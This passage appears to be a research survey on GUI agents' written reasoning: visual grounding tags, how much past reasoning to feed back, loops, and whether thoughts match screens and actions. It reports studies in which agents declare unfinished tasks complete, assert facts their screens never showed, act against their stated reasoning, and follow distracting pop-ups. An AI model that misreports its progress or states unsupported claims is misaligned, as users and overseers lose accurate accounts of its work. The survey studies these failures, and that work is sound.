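A model can also write coordinates in its thoughts without receiving a new image. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, to tag important objects in photographs with a box or a point. Another version learned from the same reasoning without the tags. All versions then went through reinforcement learning, where the tagged models shown in the table also earned rewards for accurate tags. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

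| Benchmark | Original model | No tags | Box tags | Point tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 33.3 | 21.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 |
| CountQA (counting) | 9.9 | 4.3 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| VSR (spatial) | 56.7 | 51.8 | 68.1 | 64.7 |
| EmbSpatial (spatial) | 49.1 | 20.5 | 59.9 | 60.9 |
| SpatialMQA (spatial) | 25.4 | 14.2 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| MultihopSpatial (spatial) | 22.7 | 4.8 | 37.7 | 37.0 |

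The tagged models did better on every benchmark, but their huge lead over the untagged model overstates what tags add. The untagged model's outputs kept getting shorter during reinforcement learning, and it ended up worse than the original model. Because its training failed, the comparison doesn't show how well a properly trained model would reason without tags. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tags, and the reward for writing them in the right format, helped keep training stable.

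A comparison between two box-tagged models, with and without the reward for accurate boxes, is more informative. Adding the reward improved results on all six benchmarks, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Referring to regions correctly therefore seems to help, although the equivalent reward for accurate points rather than boxes had no consistent benefit.

These results probably transfer only partly to GUI agents. In the photograph tasks, coordinates help the model reach a separate answer, such as a count. When an agent clicks a button, the coordinates are the answer, so tagging the button first mostly means giving the same answer twice. Tags might help more with an instruction like "remove the third attachment", where the agent has to distinguish between several files. They can't restore detail that the encoder has lost, and InfiGUI-R1's spatial traces gave it no clear lead in localisation.

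## Giving the agent its earlier reasoning as history

A reasoning trace adds no new information about the screen when the agent writes it. A few steps later, once the screenshot has dropped out of the input, the trace may be the only record of what was on the screen, and the agent can no longer check it for mistakes. Developers therefore have to decide how much of an agent's earlier writing to give back to it. So far, there is better evidence for returning short notes about actions and their results than for returning old thoughts in full.

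### Ten steps of a hotel search

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to compare three hotels and text Priya the name and price of the cheapest. The agent opens each hotel's page and finds the Alma is cheapest, at £94 a night. After ten steps it has reached an empty message to Priya and has to type a price it last saw several screens ago.

| History | What it records about the Alma | Tokens for ten steps |
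|---|---|---|
| Bare actions | tap(310, 840) | 150 |
| Actions with descriptions | "Tap the Alma in the list of hotels" | 350 |
| Descriptions and observed results | "The Alma's page opened. It costs £94 a night" | 600 |
| One running summary | "Rex £110, Alma £94, Park £102. Now text Priya" | 100 |
| Descriptions and full traces | Whatever the agent wrote while it was on the page | 2,450 |
| Screenshots | The page itself | 15,000 |

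These totals assume 15 tokens for an action, 20 for a description, 25 for a result and 210 for a trace, the average in GUI-Libra's data. The 1,500 tokens per screenshot come from OpenCUA, where two extra screenshots add about 3,000 tokens.

A history of bare actions or descriptions omits the price. So does a history of predicted results, because the agent writes each prediction before the page opens. A running summary can keep the price with the least overhead, but only if the agent identifies in time that the price will be needed.

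The agent also has to read its history again at every step. If each earlier step adds *c* tokens, the total over a task of *n* steps is

$$c \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Over 50 steps, that comes to about 43,000 tokens for actions with descriptions and 300,000 with full traces. Storing the results of earlier computation can reduce the computation needed at each step, but the longer text still takes up space in the model's input.

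### Past actions, screenshots and summaries

In *Less is More*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much each part of the history helps the agent. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B with three kinds of input and tested it on AITW (Android in the Wild), an offline benchmark of phone tasks.

| Input | Tokens | Computation (trillion operations) | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current screenshot | 327 | 2.45 | 62.5% |
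| With four past actions | 408 | 2.70 | 66.0% |
| With four past actions and screenshots | 1,551 | 11.90 | 69.0% |

The four actions added 3.5 points and used 81 tokens. The four screenshots added another 3.0 points but used 1,143 tokens and more than quadrupled the computation. The agent achieved most of its accuracy without any history, which is typical of an offline test, where the recording puts the agent on the right screen at every step.

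Chen and colleagues also looked at which tokens the model attends to. In the early layers, attention is spread across the old screenshots and the actions. In the later layers, the model attends little to the old screenshots and much more to the action tokens next to them. It seems to copy the relevant information from each screenshot into the tokens of the neighbouring action.

Their agent, SimpAgent, uses this to save computation. It reads the old screenshots but deletes their tokens after an early layer. During training, a second branch keeps those tokens, and a penalty pushes the two branches towards the same prediction. SimpAgent needs 27% less computation than a model that keeps all the tokens. A short action can therefore carry more information than its words, if the model has processed the screenshot along with it. An agent that receives only text about earlier steps doesn't get this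 benefit.

Summaries have helped in live tasks. In *GUI-Libra*'s tests on 115 AndroidWorld tasks, adding a summary after each step raised Qwen3-VL-4B's success rate from 27.0% to 36.5% (11 more tasks) and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 30.4% to 39.1% (10 more). Either gain could be due to chance, but the similar improvement in both models makes that less likely. AUTO-UI also gained most from text about the result of its previous action, although in that experiment GPT-4V was shown the correct action when it wrote the text.

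### Two ways to treat old thoughts

At each step, OpenCUA writes an L2 output, with a thought before the action. When that step becomes history, the agent drops the thought and keeps only the L1 part, which consists of the action description and the command. It also receives three screenshots, apparently including the current one. Wang and colleagues chose L1 because it uses fewer tokens and lets the agent keep a longer history without cutting it off.

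They tested both parts of this design by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B on 7,000 recordings and running the resulting agents on OSWorld. Agents with three screenshots did substantially better than agents with one. Using five screenshots improved results little further, added about 3,000 tokens and slowed training. With three screenshots, agents given an L2 history did worse than agents given an L1 history.

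Wang and colleagues suggest that old thoughts may introduce false statements (hallucinations) that distract the agent. This is plausible, but they didn't count false statements or remove them to see whether performance recovered. They also mention that the longer input could have made training harder. Three screenshots may already have provided most of what the old thoughts would have added. Testing the L2 history with only the current screenshot would show whether thoughts are more useful without earlier screenshots.

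UI-TARS instead keeps all its earlier thoughts but only the last few screenshots. In the hotel search, it would still have the price if it had written "the Alma costs £94" in a thought. OpenCUA would probably have lost it, because the Alma's page would no longer be among its three screenshots and the action description wouldn't normally include a price.

Wang and colleagues argue that the memory in OpenCUA's thoughts makes up for the missing text. But each thought disappears after one step, so the agent can repeat a fact only while it still has some record of it. The training data may make this problem worse, because the model that wrote the training thoughts received comments on all the earlier steps, and the trained agent doesn't. A training thought could therefore include a price that is nowhere in the agent's input, which would teach the agent to state a price whether or not its input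 contains one.

Nobody has compared the two designs in otherwise identical agents. The closest test is OpenCUA's ablation, in which short text worked better when the agent also had recent screenshots. The result is weaker evidence about tasks like the hotel search, where the agent needs a detail from much earlier.

### Training thoughts to use the past

An agent can also ignore a good history. *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, November 2025) gives an example in which the task is to find a nearby gym in the navigation app Waze and then book an Uber to it. The history shows that the agent has already entered "Trojan CrossFit" as the destination and selected it. Before the training described in the paper, the agent writes that the user wants to find a gym, and scrolls down. After the training, it notes that it has already entered the gym as the destination,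 and taps "Choose UberX".

Their method starts with supervised training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The examples include 58,000 steps with written reasoning and 100,000 in which the model summarises an action in light of the user's goal. The team then runs the trained model on recorded tasks and collects its mistakes. For each mistake, a larger model writes up to three guidelines for avoiding it.

In the first round of reinforcement learning, the model receives its wrong action, the reasoning behind it and the guidelines. It writes a reflection on the error, a new thought and a new action. The second round takes away this help, so that the model has to work from the normal prompt. It also mixes in 15,000 localisation examples. The reward for a multi-step example is

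$$r = r_{\text{format}} \times (r_{\text{action}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{memory}})$$

A separate language model sets the memory reward, giving 1 if the thought includes information from earlier steps and 0 if it doesn't. A correct click earns between 1 and 2 points for the action, so the memory reward is a fairly small bonus. But the agent earns it for any mention of earlier steps, even one that is irrelevant to the decision or comes before a wrong action.

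The next table gives step accuracy on AITW and localisation accuracy on ScreenSpot, in per cent. The middle column shows results after each model had further supervised training on AITW.

| Training | AITW | AITW, after further training | ScreenSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.8 | 65.4 | – |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| The same, with a prompt that orders attention to history | 54.4 | – | – |
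| Full method | 61.6 | 70.2 | 83.3 |

Telling the model to pay attention to its history lowered the score by 2.3 points, while the full method raised it by 4.9. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn to do this through training rather than from a prompt.

However, better use of history may account for only part of the gain. The full method adds the reflection round, the memory reward and the localisation examples to ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut ScreenSpot accuracy from 81.9% to 69.5%, whereas the full method reached 83.3%. Since many AITW steps are taps, this 14-point advantage in localisation could explain much of the difference. Training with and without the memory reward, with all else equal, would have shown how much that reward contributed.

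The results on longer tasks are more encouraging. On 103 recorded food-delivery tasks in Chinese mini-programs, averaging ten steps, the model got every step right in 24.3% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for the best of the other 3B models. This was still an offline test, so it doesn't show whether the agent could use its history to recover from its own mistakes.

At each step, GUI-Rise, another agent from 2025, assesses its progress, chooses an action and writes a compact summary, which it carries forward to the next step. Its reinforcement learning rewards a summary for leading to a correct next action. This is a stricter test than checking whether the thought mentions the past, but it covers only the next action. The Alma's price wouldn't help the agent open the next hotel's page, so this reward might not teach the agent to keep it in the summary.

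### Testing agents with their own history

Ordinary offline tests give the agent a history taken from the recording. In live use, the history contains the agent's own words, so the two situations differ even when the screens are the same. Qu and colleagues reduce this difference with what they call semi-online evaluation. For an earlier step *i*, with the recorded action *a* and the agent's own action *â*, the history contains

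$$\begin{cases} \text{the agent's own action and reasoning} & \text{if } \hat a_i = a_i \\ \text{the recorded action} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The screens still come from the recording. If the agent taps the wrong hotel at step three, the test marks the step as wrong, puts the recorded tap in the history and moves on to the recorded screen for step four.

Step accuracy rose for all eight models that Qu and colleagues tested this way, by up to 3.7 points. The thinking and instruct variants of Qwen3-VL-8B both gained about 2.4 points, so the benefit doesn't seem to require long reasoning in the history. A model may simply work better from a history written in its own style than from a recording's labels.

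In another experiment, the team replaced recorded steps in GUI-Owl-7B's history with correct steps the model had produced itself. Step accuracy rose with the share of the model's own steps. For a given share, the gain was larger when those steps were recent than when they came from early in the task. This somewhat supports keeping recent reasoning in more detail than old reasoning, a compromise that neither OpenCUA nor UI-TARS uses for its text.

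The average gain combines large improvements and large losses. When GUI-Owl-7B attempted the same steps repeatedly, its own history raised the chance of a correct decision on some steps, by an average of 45 percentage points, and lowered it on others, by an average of 39. The improvements were mostly on steps where the model had been unreliable, such as the later parts of tasks that span several apps or restrict where the agent may shop. The losses came more often on steps that needed little history, including early steps and final screens that already showed the task was finished. The extra text may have distracted the model on these steps.

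Semi-online evaluation is also easier for the agent than live use, because the agent's reasoning enters the history only if it led to the recorded action. This leaves out most of the reasoning that accompanies mistakes. The results show that a model can benefit from a history of its own successful steps, but not how it handles its failures.

Semi-online scores account for 62% of the variation in AndroidWorld success, compared with 48% for ordinary offline scores, but that advantage is uncertain. Qu and colleagues give two semi-online scores for the thinking variant of Qwen3-VL-4B, 54.84% in their main results and 57.66% in the data for this comparison. With the lower score, semi-online scores account for 54% of the variation and rank the six models no more accurately than offline scores do.

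### False statements and repeated actions

Suppose the agent misreads the Alma's price and writes "£49". A later step could catch the error while the page is still among the agent's screenshots. Once the page is gone, nothing in the history contradicts the note, and Priya gets the wrong price. If each trace had a 3% chance of containing a false statement, about 26% of ten-trace histories would contain at least one. A summary can carry the error further if the agent copies "£49" into each new version.

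The closest evidence on this risk comes from *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026), which ran Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and OpenCUA-7B on OSWorld with a history of zero, one or four earlier steps. Each step included both its screenshot and the agent's response. The two main kinds of failure were loops, in which the agent keeps repeating an action, and false success, in which it declares an unfinished task complete.

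With a longer history, fewer runs used up all their steps without looping. But many of those runs ended in false success instead, so the number of tasks completed barely increased. An agent that sees more of its own confident text may be more likely to treat the task as finished. The experiment varied the screenshots and responses together, so it can't show which of them was responsible. A direct test would be to change "£94" to "£49" in an old trace, with and without the matching screenshot, and check which price the agent sends.

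How often an agent loops also depends heavily on the model. With the usual history of four steps, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B repeated its previous action exactly on 29.8% of steps, compared with 7.1% for OpenCUA-7B, which was more likely to stop too early. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so a history with three identical clicks may make a fourth more likely.

Pointing out the problem in words often didn't help. When Lee and Choi had Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B check its recent steps and added a warning about the loop to its next prompt, the model repeated the same action 61.5% of the time. When a checking prompt rejected its claim to have finished and explained what was missing, it made the claim again 73.4% of the time. These results suggest that a written reflection is an unreliable way to correct a mistake. They don't show that agents treat everything in their history as true, because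 an agent that ignores a correct warning might also ignore a false statement in an old trace.

The team also tried adding a short written assessment before every step, covering progress so far, likely problems and what to do next. OSWorld success fell from 35.3% to 33.3%, although the 33.3% comes from a single run. Step summaries helped on AndroidWorld, but here Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B already had its last four screenshots and responses, so another account of them may have added little. The assessment also advised on the next action, and bad advice can do more harm than an incomplete record.

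Lee and Choi had more success when they limited the agent's choices. Once their system, CANDID, confirms a loop, it samples four actions and removes those that would continue the pattern. In 47.7% of these cases all four actions were different, although most were of the same type, such as clicks in different places. The agent can stop only if every valid sample indicates that the task is finished. The two rules raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's success rate from 35.3% to 38.8%, averaged over five runs, compared with 37.0% for the written loop warning. They added about 10% to the running time.

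## Whether the written reasoning matches the screen and the action

An agent's written reasoning can misdescribe the screen, or it can be correct and the agent can still take a different action. These errors need separate checks, because an agent can follow its reasoning even when the reasoning is wrong. Studies suggest that phone agents act differently from their written reasoning on between a tenth and a quarter of steps. There is less evidence on how often the reasoning is false, or on whether it causes the action at all.

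### Four combinations

In the dark theme task, the agent should tap the words "Dark theme", which lead to the schedule, and not the switch. The agent's thought and its action can each be right or wrong:

| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Right thought | Writes "The schedule is behind the words, so I'll tap them" and taps the words | Writes the same, but taps the switch |
| Wrong thought | Writes "The switch opens the schedule, so I'll tap it", but taps the words | Writes the same and taps the switch |

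In the top-left and bottom-right cells, the agent does what it wrote. In the bottom-right cell, the user still ends up with the wrong setting, so trace-action consistency doesn't measure whether a step is right.

The table also classifies a thought only by the action it calls for. If the agent falsely writes that dark theme is already on but still concludes that it should tap the words, the thought counts as right, although the false statement may stay in the agent's history for many steps. Catching such an error requires comparing each statement with the screenshot, which most research on consistency doesn't do.

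### Working out what a thought calls for

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, measured both kinds of mismatch in phone agents. They use a separate model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, to turn each thought into an action. This evaluator receives the thought, the history and the screenshot, and outputs its most likely command. If *f*(*z*) is that command, *a* the agent's own action and *ã* the recorded one, the two rates are

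$$\text{execution gap} = P(f(z) = \tilde a,\; a \neq \tilde a), \qquad \text{reasoning gap} = P(f(z) \neq \tilde a,\; a = \tilde a)$$

An execution gap is a right thought with a wrong action, and a reasoning gap is a wrong thought with a right action. The table gives both as a percentage of all steps, with the execution gap first. For AndroidControl, it uses the version with only the overall goal.

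| Agent | AiTZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

The execution gap is larger than the reasoning gap in 14 of the 18 comparisons. On average, the execution gap is 10.4% of steps and the reasoning gap is 5.0%. Dong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning correct reasoning into a precise command.

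I would expect that from an agent that knows what to tap but not exactly where, but the evaluator makes the conclusion less secure.

The evaluator, AgentCPM-GUI, needs the screenshot because a thought like "tap the confirm button below" gives no coordinates. But the screenshot also lets it find the right action on its own when the thought is vague. AgentCPM-GUI was trained on Chinese apps and reaches 91.2% step accuracy on CAGUI, compared with 61.0% for GUI-Owl-7B. GUI-Owl-7B's 21.8% execution gap on CAGUI may partly reflect the evaluator's greater accuracy on those apps.

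AgentCPM-GUI is also the evaluator for its own thoughts. On AiTZ, either the thought or the action is right and the other wrong on 12.9% of steps, although one would expect the model to repeat its own action almost every time. Differences in the prompt or in sampling probably explain some of these mismatches, and they could inflate the other agents' gaps too.

To check the evaluator, two people labelled 1,800 thoughts, and the team kept the 1,431 on which both gave the same clear answer. The evaluator agreed with them on 77% to 94% of these, depending on the agent and dataset. Even on these clearer cases, its error rate is about as large as the gaps it is supposed to measure. It was most accurate on AndroidControl, at 89% to 94%, so its results for that dataset are the most trustworthy.

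Some mismatches are also harmless. In one example, the user wants to find news podcasts in the New York Times app. UI-TARS-1.5-7B writes that it will click the back button in the top-left corner, but then uses the phone's own back command, as the person in the recording did. This counts as a reasoning gap, although the two buttons would normally do the same thing. In another example, the agent decides to close a discount pop-up before looking for a table lamp. The recording shows a different tap, so both the thought and the action count as wrong, but closing the pop-up may well have been a valid step.

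Larger models seem to have smaller gaps, though the evidence is mixed. Dong and colleagues tested UI-TARS at 2B, 7B and 72B parameters on AndroidControl and report that both gaps shrink steadily with size. They also report an execution gap above 10% for the 72B model, which conflicts with the 9.2% in their own results for the 7B models. GUI-Owl shows no consistent trend. The 32B model had a smaller execution gap than the 7B model on CAGUI and AndroidControl but a larger one on AiTZ, and its reasoning gap was larger on two of the three datasets.

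### Comparing the thought with the agent's own action

Qu and colleagues measure consistency without using the recorded action. Three larger models, GUI-Owl-32B, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and UI-Venus-Navi-72B, act as judges. Each judge reads the agent's thought and produces an action 32 times, and its most frequent action becomes its vote. If most votes match the agent's action, the step counts as consistent.

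The team tested this procedure on 324 consistent and 324 inconsistent steps that people had selected. The procedure classified 89.8% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% to 88.0% for single judges. It wrongly flagged 51 consistent steps and missed 15 inconsistent ones.

They then applied it to 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B:

| Thought and action | Right action | Wrong action | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
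| Consistent | 5,531 | 1,976 | 73.7% |
| Inconsistent | 456 | 2,037 | 18.3% |

The judges flagged 24.9% of steps as inconsistent. If they made errors at the same rate as in the validation test, the true share would be about 11.5%, because many of the flagged steps would be false alarms. This estimate is rough because the hand-picked validation steps may be easier to judge than ordinary ones.

Inconsistent steps failed far more often, but part of this link comes from the method. When a thought is reasonable but somewhat ambiguous, three capable judges will usually choose the right action, so the agent looks consistent if it also chooses that action and inconsistent if it makes a mistake. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a correct action, since nearly half of GUI-Owl-7B's wrong actions (1,976 out of 4,013) matched the thought before them.

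Qu and colleagues also sorted 108 of the inconsistent cases by type. In 66 (61.1%), the agent performed a different type of action from the one in its thought, such as tapping when it had written that it would scroll. In 40 (37.0%), the type was right but the target was wrong, and the remaining two were invalid commands. The team interprets the wrong types as errors in planning or action selection, but if the thought already calls for a scroll, the agent has a plan and fails to turn it into a command. More accurate targeting could fix at most the 37% with wrong targets. Zhang, Gao and Xu's audit of Claude likewise found some steps where the reasoning was right but the action didn't follow it.

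### Agreement without influence

A thought can match an action without having caused it. The model writes the thought first, but the screenshot may separately lead it to choose the same button when it writes the thought and when it writes the coordinates. Training on thoughts that another model wrote after seeing the correct action could encourage this.

To measure influence, a researcher has to change the thought and leave everything else alone. With *x* for the instruction, history and screenshot, *z* for the original thought and *z*′ for the edited one, the effect on an action *a* is

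$$\Delta = p(a \mid x, z) - p(a \mid x, z')$$

Suppose an agent writes that it should tap the words "Dark theme", and then does so in 95 of 100 attempts. The researcher then edits the thought to name the switch instead. If the agent still taps the words 95 times, Δ is zero and the thought had no influence, even though consistency was 95% before the edit. If it taps the words only five times, Δ is 0.9.

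Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on text questions in 2023. They cut the written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The models relied on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

The closest evidence for GUI agents comes from Qu and colleagues, who found that most of the variety in an agent's actions disappeared when its thought was held fixed. CogAgent also improved with checked thoughts from another model, which shows that supplied text can change what an agent does.

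Neither test shows which part of the thought matters. UI-TARS is prompted to write a small plan, then one sentence that names the next action and its target. That last sentence could account for the whole effect, and the description and plan before it would then matter only if they changed that sentence. A researcher could test this by deleting the rest of the thought, or by keeping the rest and changing only the last sentence.

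Another useful edit would be to change a fact in the trace, for example by writing that the note under "Dark theme" mentions a schedule that is already active when the screenshot shows otherwise. An agent that followed the text over the screenshot would be strongly influenced by its trace and would perform worse as a result.

### Rewarding agreement

If inconsistency caused most failures, training an agent to do what it writes should make it much more accurate. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, tried such training on Qwen3-VL-8B. For a step to count as faithful, the output must be based on the current screen and instruction, and the action must match the intent in the thought. If the screen doesn't support any useful action, the agent should go back, return to the home screen or stop.

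Their test has 954 ordinary steps and 677 "traps", in which they hide or erase part of the screen, or replace the instruction with one that doesn't fit the screen, so that the original action no longer makes sense.

The reward for each output is

$$r = 0.85\, r_{\text{action}} + 0.15\, \frac{s + 1}{2}$$

where *s* runs from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a clear match. A program sets *s* by looking for words in the thought that suggest typing, tapping, swiping, going back or stopping. It also compares the text to be typed and the direction of a swipe when the thought mentions them. A thought too vague to check gets a neutral score of 0.

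This rule doesn't check whether a tap lands on the element named in the thought. An agent that wrote "tap the words" and tapped the switch would pass, because both are taps. The rule would miss mismatches like the 40 wrong targets in Qu and colleagues' sample.

The next table gives the percentage of steps that are consistent under the same rule, and the percentage step accuracy on traps and ordinary steps. The modified GRPO adds imaginary rewards of 0 and 1 to each group before calculating the advantages, so a group with identical rewards still provides a training signal.

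| Training | Consistent | Traps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.1 | 13.9 | 60.4 |
| Supervised | 71.0 | 71.2 | 60.6 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 71.7 | 76.8 | 66.1 |
| The same, with consistency reward | 82.7 | 78.3 | 64.4 |
| Supervised, then modified GRPO | 74.5 | 78.6 | 66.4 |
| The same, with consistency reward | 80.4 | 80.2 | 65.6 |

The consistency reward raised consistency by 11 points with standard GRPO and by about six with the modified version. This isn't surprising, since the same rule measured consistency and set the reward. Accuracy hardly changed. The agents got ten or eleven more traps right, but they got 17 fewer ordinary steps right with standard GRPO and seven fewer with the modified version. Over all 1,631 steps, the reward led to a net loss of about seven correct steps with standard GRPO and a net gain of about four with the modified version.

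If consistency caused the entire 55-point difference in accuracy that Qu and colleagues found, an 11-point rise in consistency should have raised accuracy by about six points, or roughly 100 correct steps. The two studies use different models and definitions, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that inconsistency is often a sign of a difficult step rather than the cause of the failure. Another possibility is that the keyword rule rewards the wrong kind of agreement, and that a rule that checked the target would help more.

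Most of the improvement on traps, from 13.9% to 71.2%, came from supervised training on examples of when to go back or stop. A version that Hu and colleagues trained with the consistency reward alone scored 77.4% on traps but only 5.7% on ordinary steps. One would expect these scores from an agent that writes that it should go back, and then does so, on nearly every screen.

### Statements that the screen doesn't support

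An agent's action can match its written reasoning even when the reasoning is wrong about the screen. In one of Hu and colleagues' traps, the task is to open Microsoft Outlook, installing it if necessary, but the team has erased the Install button from the app's page. The original agent writes that it needs to click "Install" and clicks where the button would normally be. A consistency check would pass this action because it follows from the agent's thought. After training, the agent writes that the button is missing and presses Back.

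Agents can also be wrong about what their own actions did. *MobiFlow* (2026), a benchmark of 240 tasks in 20 phone apps, describes agents that tap the wrong place, fail to open the next page and continue as if it had opened. In the dark theme task, such an agent's tap would miss the words, and the agent would remain on the Display page but write that it can now set the schedule. *MobiFlow* reports this as an occasional problem and gives no count. The problem may also be more common in the benchmark than on a real phone, because the benchmark sometimes leaves the screen unchanged after a wrong action, whereas a misplaced tap on a phone often opens something else.

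Many apps display pale suggestions in an empty search box. *MobiFlow* also describes agents that mistake these suggestions for typed text and try to delete them. A thought about clearing the box would match that action but not the screen, because the box is already empty.

In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents' final answers go beyond what the agents have seen. Their benchmark has 220 tasks on live websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people listed the facts an agent must see to justify an answer, such as a price or a sofa's dimensions. A judge model extracts the evidence from the agent's screenshots and compares it with that list and with the answer's main claims.

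The table combines the English and Korean results, in per cent of all tasks. Each column adds a requirement to the one before it.

| Agent | Answer looks successful | Agent saw the needed evidence | Evidence supports the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 83.2 | 70.5 | 48.6 |
| Claude | 75.9 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| GPT | 60.9 | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 33.6 | 20.5 | 14.1 |

Gemini's score falls by more than a third when the screen must support its answers. Claude scores 15 points higher than GPT on apparent success, but slightly lower when this support is required.

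In one case, a user asks what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent reaches a page of search results on topics such as "Diabetes Burnout", then answers that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition. That statement never appeared on its screen, so the model probably drew it from its training.

The judge agreed with people on 91.3% of a sample of 126 runs. Three people also reviewed 27 of Gemini's apparent successes that the judge had marked as lacking evidence, and all three agreed in 25 cases. The standard is strict, because a correct answer from memory counts as unsupported. Nam and colleagues defend this by arguing that prices and availability change, so an agent can't know them without looking.

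These results are for final answers, and the thoughts at each step could be more or less accurate than those answers. But the results show that agents can write convincing text about a website without seeing evidence for it. A false thought could affect the next action as easily as a true one.

### Pop-ups and irrelevant content

True statements about the screen can still lead an agent to the wrong action if they draw attention to the wrong things. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, tested this with 662 screens on which a pop-up covers part of an online shop. The user only wants to browse the site, so the agent should dismiss the pop-up instead of accepting its offer.

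In the chain-of-thought prompt, the model first sees the screenshot without the user's goal and lists the possible actions. It then receives the goal and chooses one of those actions. The table compares this prompt with a direct one for four of the eight models tested with both. The figures are percentages of screens.

| Model | Dismissed the pop-up | Followed the pop-up | Invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|
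| GPT-4o | 86.6 → 38.3 | 6.5 → 16.1 | 6.8 → 45.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3 → 42.6 | 11.9 → 17.0 | 10.8 → 40.3 |
| MiniCPM | 14.6 → 26.3 | 27.9 → 48.6 | 57.5 → 25.1 |
| Qwen-VL-plus | 7.4 → 15.0 | 27.1 → 76.9 | 68.9 → 8.1 |

All eight models followed the pop-up more often with the two-stage prompt. For the weaker models, much of the increase came from fewer invalid answers. When MiniCPM gave a valid action, it followed the pop-up about 65% of the time with either prompt. For GPT-4o, that share rose from 7% to 30% with the two-stage prompt, so the prompt did change which valid actions it chose.

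With this prompt, the model makes its list before it knows the goal, whereas most GUI agents know the goal when they write their thoughts. The result is therefore better evidence against observations that catalogue the whole screen than against reasoning about the task. AUTO-UI had similar trouble with screen descriptions that GPT-4V wrote without knowing the user's request.

Mistakes in the list can't fully explain the distraction. When Ma and colleagues gave the models an accurate list of the available actions, along with the goal and the screenshot, GPT-4o produced almost no invalid actions. But it followed the pop-up on 26.0% of screens, four times as often as with the direct prompt. One possible reason is that a pop-up's button, which looks like an advertisement on the screen, looks like any other option in a list.

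All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer agents may handle pop-ups better. Text about the screen can also help agents rather than distract them. According to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), other studies have found agents more robust when they receive the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot.
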